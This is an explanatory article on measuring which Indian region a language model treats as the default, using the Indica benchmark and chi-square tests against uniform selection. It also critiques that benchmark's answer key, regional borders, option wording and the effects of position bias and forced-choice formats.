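# Measuring geographic bias in language model outputs with chi-square tests against uniform regional selection

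## What it means for a model to treat one region as the default

People ask language models about the customs of whole countries, but in a large country the answer often depends on the region. In *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) asked people from five parts of India to name the most common gift for new parents in their region. Participants from the North said jewelry, those from the South said bangles, those from the East and West said clothes, and those from Central India said jewelry and sweets.

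The same question about "India", with no region named, has no single correct answer. A model can list the regional practices or ask where the parents live. If it gives one short answer instead, that answer will be the practice of some part of India, and the model has in effect treated that part as the default. This is easy to miss because the answer isn't false. "Jewelry" is a good answer for North India, but a reader can't tell from that word alone that people elsewhere would have answered differently.

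Geographic bias is a systematic tilt in a model's outputs toward some places or their practices. For example, a model has this bias if, across questions about gifts, greetings and festival food, it gives the North Indian practice more often than chance would explain. A single answer, such as "jewelry" for a gift, isn't evidence of bias, because any sensible answer would match some region.

A region-agnostic question is a question about a country's customs that names no region. Put "In South India," in front of it and it becomes a region-named question. A model's default region is the region whose practice it gives most often in reply to region-agnostic questions. (Some region will come first in any count, even if the model picks its answers by lottery. So the label means little until a statistical test has ruled the lottery out.)

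These definitions concern only outputs, so a model can have Central India as its default region without internally representing it as typical of the whole country. Madhusudan and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that models treat Central and North Indian practices "as representative" of Indian culture. They may be right, but the same counts would appear if the model favored certain practices for reasons unrelated to region (jewelry is an ordinary gift in many places) and those practices happened to be the ones that people in the North reported.

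### Knowledge, judgement and assumption

Researchers use "geographic bias" and "regional bias" for several different measurements. *Regional Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, uses a definition that covers both a model's preferences among places and its errors about them. It helps to distinguish the accuracy of a model's answers about a region, its judgments of people from there, and the region whose practice its answers follow when the question names none, because a model can do well on any one of these and badly on the others.

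Researchers measure what a model knows about a region by naming the region in a question and marking the answer. Madhusudan and colleagues did this with 1,630 questions, and the eight models they tested were fully correct on only 13.4 to 20.9 per cent of them. Most of the remaining answers were partly right, usually with extra material that the residents' answer did not contain. A regional bias in knowledge would appear as differences in score between regions, but these were only three to five percentage points. The same models favoured some regions much more strongly when they had to choose between regional practices with no region named. A model's tendency to treat one region as the default therefore need not come from knowing more about that region.

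In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) describe this as the difference between a model's capabilities and its propensities. Their example is the legal drinking age in Indonesia. A model may be able to state it when a user asks about Indonesia by name, but still give the American figure to someone who asks in Indonesian without naming a country.

There is direct evidence that models can have knowledge about a culture without applying it by default. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) compares answers to English questions that state the culture with answers to local-language questions that do not. Models did better when the question stated the culture, but this comparison is weak evidence on its own because it changes the language as well as the context. Stronger evidence came from adding a single culturally specific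 word, such as the name of a local dish or currency, before the question that gave no context, which reduced the gap dramatically. One word can't have taught the models anything about the culture, so they must already have had much of the knowledge and applied it only when the prompt contained a cue to the place.

Much of the work on "geographic bias" concerns a separate matter, how models judge people from different places. In an early example, *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased* (2024), models rated locations on likability, attractiveness, morality, intelligence and work ethic. Di, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to regions within one country in *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making*. They had six models score people from each of China's 34 provincial-level regions on eight traits, including friendliness and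 ambition. The models then chose between pairs of candidates for study places, jobs and social roles who differed only in region. In 20 of the 54 combinations of model and task, the model always chose candidates from one region and never chose candidates from another.

That result does not directly show which region a model treats as the default. A model could rate people from Shanghai as the most capable in China and still describe a Sichuan dish when asked what Chinese families eat.

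Mor-Lan and colleagues measured which country a model assumes when a question doesn't name one. They wrote 44 questions such as "What is the emergency phone number?", had annotators translate them into 12 languages, and collected the correct answers for 49 countries and territories. Only the language of each question hints at a place. Across 32 models, replies to the non-English questions contained the American answer about 50 per cent of the time. Because other countries share some American answers, about 26 per cent would be expected from overlap alone. The chi-square procedure applies the same idea within a single country, where the language of the question is even less of a clue to location.

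### Forced choice, with and without place names

In a forced choice, the model must pick exactly one option from a list and may not decline or hedge. What the choice can show depends heavily on whether the options name places.

The prompts in *Regional Bias in Large Language Models* name regions or strongly suggest them. In one, equally talented football teams from Spain and India meet in a final, and the model must say in a single word who will win. The researchers regard picking either side as unwarranted. Their score is the share of 100 prompts on which the model picked a side, scaled from 0 to 10. Of ten models tested in the summer of 2024, GPT-3.5 scored highest at 9.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowest at 2.5. Because the score ignores which side the model picked, a model that always chose at random between the two would get 10 without favoring any region. The score therefore measures how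 readily a model picks a side, not whether it favors a region.

Unlabelled options, by contrast, describe a practice without saying which region it comes from. For the gift question, Madhusudan and colleagues give the options as jewelry, bangles, clothes and sweets (they shorten the Central Indian answer, "jewelry and sweets", to "sweets"). The instructions tell the model that the question is about Indian cultural practices and that it must reply with a single letter, so choosing an option is not a mistake. The model also can't favour a region simply because its name appears on the list. Any tilt toward a region becomes visible only when the researchers look up which region each chosen practice belongs to and add up the results over many questions.

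### Indica

The gift question comes from Indica, a collection of 515 questions and answers about everyday life in India. Sangmitra Madhusudan of Emory University and five co-authors released it in January 2026 and published the paper that July in the proceedings of the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The questions cover eight areas of life, from gift-giving and festivals to finance and traffic, with answers from residents of North, South, East, West and Central India. The researchers used the 79 questions on which at least three regions had distinct answers to test which region's practice a model picks when the question names none. They put these to eight models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. All eight picked Central and North Indian practices more often than expected, on average by 37 per cent for Central India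 and 21 per cent for the North. The abstract gives the excess as 30 to 40 per cent, which fits Central India better than the North. The models mostly picked Western and Eastern practices less often than expected.

"Over what one would expect" is the phrase that needs explaining, and it is where the chi-square test comes in.

### A die rolled 60 times

Suppose someone rolls a die 60 times to find out whether it is fair. A fair die would show each face 10 times on average, but the counts can differ a little from 10 by chance alone. The difficulty is deciding how large the differences across all six faces must be, taken together, to suggest that the die is unfair.

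A chi-square goodness-of-fit test does this by comparing two sets of numbers. OpenStax's *11.2 Goodness-of-Fit Test*, a textbook chapter, describes them as the observed values, which are the data, and the expected values, which are what one would expect to get if the null hypothesis were true. The null hypothesis is the dull possibility under test, in this case that the die is fair. For each face, one takes the difference between the observed and the expected count, squares it, and divides by the expected count. The sum over all the faces is the chi-square statistic:

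χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

Squaring the differences between observed and expected counts stops positive and negative differences from cancelling out. Each square is then divided by the expected count, because a difference of 10 is large when the expected count is 10 and very small when it is 1,000.

| Face | Observed | Expected | (Observed − expected)² / expected |
|---|---|---|---|
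| 1 | 5 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 9 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 8 | 10 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 0.0 |
| 6 | 20 | 10 | 10.0 |
| Total | 60 | 60 | 13.4 |

If the die is fair, the total exceeds 11.07 in about 5% of sets of 60 rolls and exceeds 15.09 in about 1%. (These values are for five degrees of freedom, because the sixth count follows from the other five and the number of rolls.) A fair die gives a total of 13.4 or more in about 2% of sets, so the p-value is 0.02. This is below the common threshold of 0.05, so we reject the null hypothesis that the die is fair. With a threshold of 0.01, we would not reject it.

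The sixes contribute 10 of the 13.4, so the separate terms show that most of the deviation comes from that face. The statistic can't show the cause. The die could be loaded or chipped, or the person rolling it could be influencing how it lands.

Indica applies a chi-square test to how often a model chooses each region. The null hypothesis is that the model picks among the options at random, with each region equally likely.

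### The steps in order

The whole procedure runs as follows, with Indica's own numbers where they help.

1. Divide the country into regions and write questions about everyday customs that residents of any region could answer.
2. Ask residents of each region what people there do, and accept an answer for the region only if enough of them agree (in Indica, four out of five). The result is the regional answer key, the record of which practice belongs to which region.
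3. Keep the questions on which the regions differ. If everyone in India did the same thing, a model's choice could not favour anyone.
4. Turn each distinct practice into an unlabelled option. Regions that share a practice share an option, as the East and the West do with clothes.
5. Put each question to the model many times, shuffling the options so that a habit of choosing "A" does not pass for a preference among regions. Each presentation of a question is a run. Indica has 30 runs for each of its 79 questions, which makes 2,370 for a model that answers every time.
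6. Look up each chosen option in the answer key and credit the region it belongs to. When several regions share the option, split the credit equally, so that "clothes" earns the East half a point and the West the other half. A region's total is its observed count.
7. Work out the expected count, which is the credit each region would collect on average if the model chose among the options at random. This need not be the same for every region. With four options for the gift question, the North can expect a quarter of a point per run, while the East and the West can expect an eighth each.
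8. Compute the chi-square statistic from the two sets of counts and find its p-value. A small p-value means that random choice would seldom produce counts so far from the expected ones.
9. Divide each region's observed count by its expected count. This is the selection ratio, and a value above 1 means that the model picked the region's practice more often than random choice would. The chi-square statistic is a single number for all the regions together, so it takes the ratios to show which of them gained and which lost.

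## Finding out what people in each region do

A model's choice of "jewelry" counts toward North India only because the answer key lists jewelry as the North Indian practice. If the key is wrong, the choice counts toward the wrong region, and the later calculations won't reveal the mistake.

### Writing 611 questions

Madhusudan and colleagues took their topics from the *Outline of Cultural Materials*, an index anthropologists use to sort information about societies into more than 700 subcategories. They chose 18 subcategories across Indica's eight areas of life and left out those that deal more with institutions than with daily life, such as educational theory.

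GPT-4 then suggested eight to ten topics for each subcategory, and the researchers kept 39 topics in all. For each topic they wrote a few questions by hand, had GPT-4 produce more in the same style, and edited the results into 611 questions. They had asked GPT-4 for topics on which at least 70 per cent of a cultural group would agree, so the questions probably lean toward settled customs.

### Four out of five

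The researchers recruited five people from each of the five regions through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant had spent more than half their life in the region. All 25 answered all 611 questions in their own words, for a total of 15,275 answers. The questions came in 41 forms that took 20 to 67 minutes each, so each participant spent between about 14 and 46 hours answering and was paid $8 an hour. Every question began with "In your region" to remind participants to describe local practice.

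To apply the four-out-of-five rule, GPT-4o first judged which replies were equivalent, and two authors then reviewed every case. Wording didn't matter, so "touch feet" and "feet touching" counted as the same gesture. Where fewer than four participants agreed, the key is blank for that region. The researchers dropped the 96 questions that were blank for every region. The remaining 515 questions have 1,630 regional answers out of a possible 2,575.

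A blank doesn't mean that the region lacks a usual practice. Suppose the five participants are a random sample of their region. The chance that at least four of them name a practice then depends on how common it is:

| Share of the region's people who would name the practice | Chance that at least four of five participants name it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 19% |
| 60% | 34% |
| 70% | 53% |
| 80% | 74% |
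| 90% | 92% |

A practice that 70 per cent of people would name therefore has nearly an even chance of being left out of the key, while one that only half would name has about a one in five chance of being recorded in it as the practice of the whole region.

The East has the fewest answers, 276 compared with 354 for the West. Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that the East is more diverse internally. It may be, but a single participant who often gave vague or unusual replies could have had much the same effect, because the other four would then all have had to agree.

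### How often the regions agree

When two regions both had an answer, they usually had the same one. Agreement ranged from 60.1 per cent between the South and East to 68.3 per cent between the North and Central India, which border each other and share Hindi as a major language. The order of the pairs is uncertain because each pair had about 220 questions in common, which gives a margin of error of roughly six percentage points.

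Agreement among all five regions was rarer. Only 132 of the 515 questions had an answer from every region, and all five answers matched on 52 of those, or 39.4 per cent. The paper's abstract gives this figure as a share of "questions", which a reader could easily take to mean all 515, but 52 is only about 10 per cent of 515. The remaining 383 questions lack an answer from at least one region, so they can't show whether all five agree.

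The paper's rates for separate areas of life use the larger denominator, without saying so. Multiplying each rate by the number of questions in that area gives whole numbers that add up to 52:

| Area of life | Questions | All five regions agree | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic and transport | 53 | 12 | 22.6% |
| Education | 58 | 8 | 13.8% |
| Clothing and adornment | 59 | 8 | 13.6% |
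| Communication | 47 | 6 | 12.8% |
| Interpersonal relations | 86 | 9 | 10.5% |
| Finance | 53 | 4 | 7.5% |
| Food | 50 | 3 | 6.0% |
| Festivals and rituals | 109 | 2 | 1.8% |

Some of the low rates surely reflect real differences. For example, when asked about games at harvest festivals, participants from the South named Jallikattu, in which people try to hold on to a running bull, and those from Central India named kite flying. But a rate can also be low because some regions reached no consensus on an answer. Madhusudan and colleagues read the 13.8 per cent for education as a sign that regional practices persist despite national curricula. But one of their education questions was whether universities expect applicants to have extracurricular activities, and only the East reached a consensus on it. That question lowers the rate for education without showing that any two regions differ.

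### When two answers count as the same

When asked which fabrics are auspicious for celebrations, participants from North, West and Central India agreed on silk, while those from the South agreed on silk and cotton. Madhusudan and colleagues count this as a disagreement because they treat two regions as agreeing only if both reported exactly the same practice.

GPT-4o, which again made the first judgement, followed a looser rule: it was told to find agreement if any idea in one region's answer matched any idea in the other's. The human reviewers overrode it in 636 of 2,197 comparisons between regions (28.9 per cent), and in 634 of those they changed "agree" to "disagree". Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o found too much agreement. But many of these changes must come from the difference between the two rules, since a model that followed its instructions perfectly would have matched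 "silk" with "silk and cotton".

Some of it may still come from GPT-4o scoring too generously. *DIWALI* (2025), a study of how well models adapt texts to Indian culture, compared scores from human raters with scores from two language models. For every system tested, the models gave higher scores for cultural relevance than the human raters did.

Whatever the mix of causes, the choice of rule has a large effect on how regional Indian customs appear to be. By GPT-4o's judgements, pairs of regions agreed 87.9 per cent of the time, and after the human review 59.1 per cent. For agreement among all five regions, the rate fell from 70.8 to 46.2 per cent. So the paper's conclusion that everyday knowledge in India is mainly regional holds under the strict rule and would probably fail under the loose one. (These figures come from an appendix and don't fit the main text. The appendix has 49 agreements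 in 106 questions where the main text has 52 in 132, and its 59.1 per cent for all pairs together is lower than the lowest rate for any single pair. It probably describes an earlier version of the data.)

The strict rule also affects the bias test. The Central Indian answer to the gift question includes jewelry, but when a model picks "jewelry", the test counts that choice only toward the North.

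Chance can also create differences of this kind. Suppose two regions have identical customs, and in both, everyone names silk and 60 per cent of people also name cotton. By the table above, cotton has a 34 per cent chance of entering each region's answer. It therefore has a 45 per cent chance of entering only one region's answer, in which case the key would record a regional difference that doesn't exist.

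The two reviewers agreed on every judgement, and the appendix lists more than 4,800. Their agreement is weak evidence that other people would make the same judgements, because both reviewers were authors of the study and could see GPT-4o's verdict and the participants' replies on the same screen.

### Who the 25 people were

India has more than 1.4 billion people, so each participant represents over 50 million of them. Madhusudan and colleagues acknowledge that recruiting through Prolific may favor Indians who speak English and spend time online, and that customs in rural areas may differ.

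The participants may not have been living in India. Prolific's *Participant FAQs* require people to live in a supported country, and the list of those countries, mostly OECD members, does not include India. Madhusudan and colleagues don't say where their participants lived. If they were emigrants, they could still have met the condition of having spent more than half their lives in the region, but some would have been describing customs from memory.

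Small panels are common in this kind of research. *RegioZH* (2026), a test of how well models understand regional varieties of Chinese, used three annotators for each region. Yet people from one culture often disagree. *CuBEs* (2026) had at least five people from each of 12 cultures judge conversations with language models. Agreement among the Americans was only 0.359, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This shows how much results can depend on which five people take part, though it doesn't show that Indica's participants were unreliable, because judging a conversation is harder than naming a common gift.

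Adding more questions does not reduce this problem in Indica. The same five people answered every question for Central India, so their peculiarities don't tend to cancel out as they would if different people had answered each question. If those five were more urban or more widely travelled than the other participants, their answers might be closer to the descriptions of India common in English-language writing, and models would pick them more often. The results would then look exactly like a preference for Central India. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to recruit a second panel in each region and see whether models still pick the same regions' answers most often.

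Recruiting more widely within India is possible. For *DOSA*, Seth, Ahuja and colleagues (2024) gathered 615 foods, crafts, rituals and other items from 260 participants who identified with 19 Indian states. Their survey used Karya, a company that gives digital work to economically disadvantaged Indians, and reached people in both towns and villages. Even so, they accepted only participants with at least 12 years of schooling and a working knowledge of English.

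### Where the borders run

"South India" in Indica covers eight states and territories, whose people speak Malayalam, Tamil, Kannada, Telugu and other languages and celebrate different festivals. Five participants can't include someone from each. If customs vary within the South, the five will often disagree, leaving the answer key with no entry for the region. A researcher who treated Kerala as its own region might find a clear consensus on the same question.

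The same data about the same people can give different results when researchers group them into different areas, which geographers call the modifiable areal unit problem. Wong (2004), in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem (MAUP)*, traces the term to a 1979 study by Openshaw and Taylor, although other researchers had noticed parts of the problem in 1934. Results can change when researchers use areas of a different size, such as 28 states instead of five regions, or when they keep the same number of areas and move only the borders.

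In *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem in Political Science*, Lee, Rogers and Soifer (2025) measured the correlation between population density and the Democratic share of the 2020 presidential vote within each US state, using counties, school districts, congressional districts and several other units. The correlation was usually positive, but its strength depended on the unit. With congressional districts, it ranged from almost −1 in Idaho to almost +1 in Minnesota and Louisiana. Idaho's result is less striking than it looks, because the state has only two such districts, and a correlation between two points is always −1 or +1 unless one of the quantities is the same in both. In simulations, changing the size of the areas and shifting their borders even reversed the direction of some relationships.

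The same problem affects a test for a default region, because the number of regions determines how often each one should come up. Suppose a model picks the practices of Indica's five regions equally often, 20 per cent each. Merging North and Central India, which agree more than any other pair, would give the combined region 40 per cent of the choices, while equal selection among four regions would give it 25 per cent. The test would now find a large bias where it had found none, even though the model's answers were the same.

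Lee and colleagues argue that the best defense is a good reason for choosing one set of borders over another. Madhusudan and colleagues say that their five regions follow groupings common in earlier large studies of India, and they cite two, a review of blood groups and a review of neural tube defects, a kind of birth defect. Neither topic gives much reason to expect customs to change at those borders. Seth and colleagues have a stronger justification for using states, because India drew many of its state borders along linguistic and ethnic lines.

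Lee and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with several sets of borders when no single set is clearly right. Indica's data would allow merging whole regions, but five participants per region are too few to split one. Madhusudan and colleagues say their budget ruled out finer divisions.

### Earlier work within one country

Madhusudan and colleagues call Indica the first benchmark to test whether everyday cultural knowledge varies within a nation, and the first empirical evidence that it does. Both claims need qualifying, because Seth and colleagues had already described their 2024 paper as the first to explore cultures geographically within a country, and *SANSKRITI* (2025) tested models' knowledge of the culture of all 28 Indian states and 8 union territories. These two papers mostly cover named things such as dishes, dances and monuments, which Madhusudan and colleagues class as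 facts rather than common sense.

Mahendra, Baldwin and colleagues (2024) built *IndoCulture* to test language models on cultural common sense in eleven Indonesian provinces. From 58 applicants, they chose 22 writers, two for each province, who had lived there for at least ten years. The writers covered 12 topics, including weddings, food, death and farming. For each item, they wrote an opening sentence, a correct continuation and two plausible wrong ones. In one item, a man from Aceh wears traditional dress at his wedding, and the model must decide whether he carries a *rencong* (a kind of dagger), a machete or a *sikin* at his waist.

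The two writers from each province then answered each other's items, and the researchers discarded any that the second writer got wrong. After further editing, 2,429 of the 3,162 items remained. Reviewers judged 76 per cent of these to be specific to one province, with shares ranging from 58 per cent in West Java to 90 per cent in South Sulawesi. The writers had set out to describe their own provinces, so these shares are poor estimates of how much Indonesian customs vary. They do show that researchers had documented regional differences in everyday knowledge well before Indica.

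*IndoCulture* can't show which region a model defaults to, however. Its writers chose wrong answers that might be right elsewhere in Indonesia, but the data don't record where, so a wrong choice can't count toward any other province. *CARTE* (Carneiro, Xypolopoulos and colleagues, 2026) likewise tests what models know about each of the 13 regions of mainland France and Corsica. Indica's participants all answered the same questions, so its answer key can link one region's practice to the alternatives people reported elsewhere.

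## Asking the model to choose between unlabelled practices

### Which questions qualify

Madhusudan and colleagues wrote a multiple-choice question only where at least three regions had reported distinct practices. The gift question qualifies, as does a question about when shops most often offer discounts. Participants from North, West and Central India agreed on Diwali, those from the South on Diwali and Pongal, and those from the East on Durga Puja. The question about auspicious fabrics doesn't qualify, because the key has only two different answers, "silk" and "silk and cotton".

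This rule leaves 79 of the 515 questions (15 per cent), each with three to five options. For the other 436, the regions agreed too much or too few regions had an answer in the key. Festivals and rituals account for 18 of the 79 questions, interpersonal relations for 16, and traffic and transport for only 2.

This rule limits the result to customs on which Indians differ a good deal. A model could lean heavily toward Central India on these 79 questions and still answer most of the others in ways that are right in several regions.

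### What the model sees

The prompt introduces the question as one about Indian cultural practices, includes the request "Please select the most appropriate answer from the given options," and requires a single letter as the answer. The options do not include "it depends on the region".

The models almost always complied. Adding up the published counts shows that only about 25 of the 18,960 runs produced no credited answer, nearly all from DeepSeek-V3.2.

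Madhusudan and colleagues ran every question at a temperature of 1.0. Temperature controls how much chance enters a model's output. At 0, the model always gives its most probable answer, so a slight preference for jewelry would look like a total one. At 1.0, it picks answers in proportion to their probabilities. A model that puts 70 per cent of its probability on jewelry will pick it in about 21 of 30 runs, so the count shows how strong the preference is.

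### Why the options name no places

A more common way to look for geographic bias is to name two places and make the model choose between them. In *The silicon gaze*, Kerche, Zook and Graham (2026) did this with 20.3 million queries to GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, between March and May 2025. A typical query was "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?" They separately instructed the model to reply with the name only, adding "You have to pick one." They wrote 311 comparisons, on topics from corruption to the quality of the bread, and used them on countries, states, cities and neighbourhoods. For 197 countries, a single comparison takes 38,612 queries, because every pair is put to the model in both orders.

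A country gained a point if the model chose it in both orders and lost a point if the model rejected it in both. If the answer changed with the order, the comparison was a tie and neither country scored. About 16 per cent of the comparisons between countries ended in a tie or a refusal. Ties and refusals were most common for insulting questions, such as those about ugliness or stupidity, and least common for questions about matters such as safety and political stability.

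When the researchers repeated an identical query, the model gave the same answer 97 per cent of the time. The order of the countries could still have had a large influence, because a model that always picked the country named first would give the same answer to every repeated query, but each pair would tie when the order was reversed.

The method works well for finding out how a model ranks named places. It can't reveal a default region, because asking whether France or Chad has better bread already specifies which places to compare. The names also carry associations that can affect the answer. Brunei and the Marshall Islands came last when the researchers asked about artistic people and good bread, and Kerche and colleagues suspect this is because little has been written about them. A model may reject a name simply because it rarely appeared in the training data.

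FAZE, the scoring method from *Regional Bias in Large Language Models*, also relies on names. In one prompt, airport security officers stop Ali from Pakistan and William from the UK over strange objects in their bags, and the model must say in one word whose objects were harmless. Answering with either name counts as bias. The researchers ran each prompt only once per model, in one order, through ordinary chat interfaces, so they can't separate a preference for a place from a preference for whichever name came first, or from chance. They describe FAZE as a screening tool. Unlike Indica, it can detect whether a model will decline to choose when it has no good reason to prefer either side.

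Even when the options are unlabelled, a model may be able to infer the region from the practice itself. Pongal is a South Indian harvest festival, and Durga Puja is a major festival in Bengal, in the East. The answer from West India about greeting a friend's parent includes the Marathi titles "Kaka" and "Kaku". Madhusudan and colleagues say that the models choose without knowing which region each option comes from, which is plausible for an option like "clothes" but much less so for "Durga Puja".

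A model can under-select a region because it has accurate information about that region's practices. Suppose it has learned that Durga Puja is mainly an Eastern festival and that people celebrate Diwali in most of India. Asked about India as a whole, it will sensibly pick Diwali, and the East will lose a selection. One could check how often this happens by asking the model to match the same options to regions. If it under-selects the East and West only on options that it can match, then a lack of information about those regions is a poor explanation.

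### Position and letter

The letters and order of the options also affect which one a model chooses. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023), Zheng and colleagues found that models favour certain letters, such as A, regardless of the text next to them, and that an option's place in the list has a smaller and less regular effect. Researchers still disagree about which matters more. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, concludes that reordering the options is the only workable remedy for anyone who uses a model through its developer's interface and sees only its text.

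Madhusudan and colleagues follow this advice. They cite a 2025 paper by Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber that describes multiple-choice evaluation as flawed but fixable.

Shuffling doesn't cure the habit. A model that likes A will go on picking A, but A will be jewelry in one run and clothes in the next, so the habit spreads credit evenly over the options. Suppose a question has *n* options and the letter alone decides a share *s* of the runs. In the other runs, the model picks its favourite practice. The favourite then receives this share of the choices:

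(1 − s) + s/n

Suppose a model would always choose "jewelry" from four shuffled options, except that in 40 per cent of runs it picks a particular letter regardless of content. It will then choose "jewelry" 70 per cent of the time. Position bias therefore can't by itself create a default region in a shuffled test, but it can partly hide one by making the counts look more like random choice. It can also distort comparisons between models, because the model with the stronger position bias will seem to have less geographic bias.

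(Random shuffling is a little uneven. Over 30 runs of a four-option question, jewelry will usually come first somewhere between 5 and 10 times, when perfect balance would be seven and a half. Most of this evens out over 79 questions. Rotating the options through every position would avoid it.)

In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how strong these habits are in two of Indica's models. They used MMLU, which has about 14,000 exam questions with four options each, and compared the scores when the correct answer was always at A, always at B, always at C and always at D. The table gives the gap between the best and worst positions in percentage points.

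| Model | Letter only | After "Let's think step by step" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |

GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, which both appear in Indica, have small gaps. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have less position bias, but this does not always hold. DeepSeek-V4 is larger than V3.2, yet its gap is five times as wide when it answers with only a letter. Reasoning before answering narrowed the gap for most models, but Indica's prompt does not allow any written reasoning.

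Small gaps on exam questions may also understate the problem for questions about customs. A model that knows the right answer to an exam question will choose it under any letter. *Bits or permutations* (2026) summarises results from Tamba, who could detect position bias in four commercial models only where their accuracy was between roughly 60 and 95 per cent. Above that, the models were right too often for the order to make a visible difference. "What is the most common gift for new parents?" has no right answer for India as a whole, so a model may well be undecided.

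The order of the options has the most influence when a model is undecided. Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, tested 41 models on 12 benchmarks and asked each model every question once for each rotation of its options. The answer tended to change with the order when the model's two leading options were close in probability. Given one question whose answer changed and one whose answer didn't, you could typically tell which was which 85 per cent of the time from how close those two options were.

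Ok and colleagues also show why counting letters is not enough to rule out an effect of order. When every option has appeared equally often in every position, the unevenness of the letters is exactly a product:

spread of letter shares = flip rate × positional skew

The flip rate is the share of questions on which the answer changes with the order of the options. The positional skew measures how unevenly the answers to those questions are distributed across the letters. A model with a flip rate of 40 per cent and a skew of 0.1 has the same spread, 0.04, as a model with a flip rate of 10 per cent and a skew of 0.4. If the skew is zero, the answers are distributed evenly across the letters, however many of them depend on the order. Measuring how far order influenced the choices in Indica would require checking, for individual questions, whether the chosen practice changed when only the order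 did.

The option letter is the least worrying influence on a model's choice. If a model has no clear preference between jewelry and sweets and picks by letter in each run, shuffling the options will split its choices about equally between the two, which fairly reflects the lack of preference.

### Wording

Shuffling the options doesn't correct for differences in their wording, and some options are broader than others. Bangles, the South Indian option in the gift question, are a kind of jewelry, so a model may pick "jewelry" because the word is more general. That answer still counts as a choice of the North.

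A question about how pilgrims travel shows the same problem more clearly. Participants from North and Central India said that pilgrims travel by train and bus. Those from the South said on foot or by bus or car, and those from the East and West said by public or private transport or on foot. The Eastern and Western answer covers nearly every way of travelling. A model that favours the answer least likely to be wrong would choose it, so the East and West would be selected more often because their answer is vague.

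So broad wording doesn't always help the same region. It would bias the overall result only if some regions' answers were broader than others' across many questions. That could happen, because the same five people supplied all of a region's answers. If the participants from Central India tended to answer in general terms, a model that tends to choose general terms would appear to favour Central India.

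Composite answers can also affect which region a model picks. If the Central Indian option for the gift question had been the full "jewelry and sweets" instead of "sweets", a model that treats jewelry as the usual gift might have picked it over the Northern option. Elsewhere in the answer key, the South has "Diwali and Pongal" where three other regions have "Diwali". A model might pick the composite because it covers more, or avoid it because half of it is wrong for most of India. The effect on any region is hard to predict, but the dataset is public, so anyone could count how many composite options each region has and how often the models picked them.

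The length of an answer could also affect the model's choice. The answers in the key range from single words such as "silk" to a 19-word sentence on how to greet a friend's parent. If a model favours longer answers, it will more often choose regions whose participants wrote more. The published procedure does not match the options for length or detail. One could compare the results on questions whose options are all short and equally specific, but with only 79 questions, there may be too few of these to support a firm conclusion.

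### The most appropriate answer

The instruction may have a larger effect than any of these details. The instruction is to give the "most appropriate" answer to a question about Indian practices, and in the gift example the question is about the "most common" gift. A reader would reasonably take this to mean whatever is most common in India as a whole. Someone who knew the country perfectly would then give the same answer in all 30 runs. The null hypothesis is that the model chooses at random, although the instruction doesn't call for that.

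The word "appropriate" is also vague. It could mean common, traditional, polite or safe to recommend to a stranger, so two models that give the same factual answers could choose different practices because they interpret the word differently.

If models favour the most widespread practice, they should more often choose the practices of regions that share customs with others. This fits the results for North and Central India, whose answers agree more than those of any other pair, but it doesn't fit the West well. Over all of Indica's questions, Western answers matched Central ones 65.0 per cent of the time and Northern ones 63.7 per cent, the next-highest rates, yet the models picked Western practices 27 per cent less often than expected. This is only a rough check, because the agreement rates come from the whole dataset, while the 79 questions are the ones with the most disagreement. It also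 treats every region as equally populous. Still, it suggests that a simple preference for widely shared answers doesn't fully explain the results.

### How much depends on the format

Madhusudan and colleagues varied the order of the options but used the same instruction throughout. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, give reason to think that other features of the format matter too. They tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 questions from international opinion surveys. In one experiment they reversed the answer scale, so that it started with either "not at all important" or "very important". In another they asked for either the number of an answer or its full text. Neither change affects the meaning of the question, but the models' answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between the answers of people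 in different countries (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1).

Khan and colleagues then had the models compare job applicants' cover letters that differed in cultural tone, such as individualist or collectivist, with 100 pairs for each of six cultural dimensions. This time they varied the number of points on the rating scale, the role the model played, and whether it had to give reasons. They also compared rating two letters side by side with rating each separately. Asking for reasons hardly altered the preference on power distance, which measures how far people accept hierarchy (effect size 0.015), but the effect size was 0.770 on long-term against short-term orientation.

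The 30 runs do not protect against this kind of instability, because they all share the same instruction. If Madhusudan and colleagues had asked for the text of the answer, or allowed a sentence of reasoning, the counts might have been different. Khan and colleagues describe the preferences they found as erratic, but in Indica all eight models lean toward the same two regions, and erratic shifts would be unlikely to produce that agreement. Something in the prompt could still explain it if it pushed every model in the same direction, as the words "most appropriate" might.

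In their last experiment, Khan and colleagues tested how the lack of a neutral option affects a model's choices. Mazeika and colleagues had earlier made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that it valued some nationalities above others. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries. GPT-4o again favoured some countries on a four-point scale with no midpoint, but it chose "no preference" for every pair when a five-point scale included that option.

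Khan and colleagues infer that the format largely produced the earlier ranking. Alternatively, GPT-4o may have a slight leaning that it expresses only when it has to choose. Either way, a forced choice doesn't show what a model would do if it could decline to choose. In Indica, the natural neutral option would be "it varies by region". That is the best answer to the gift question, but a model that would have given it had to pick one region's practice instead. Adding the option would show which models recognise that customs vary, but it would also leave fewer regional choices for inferring a default region.

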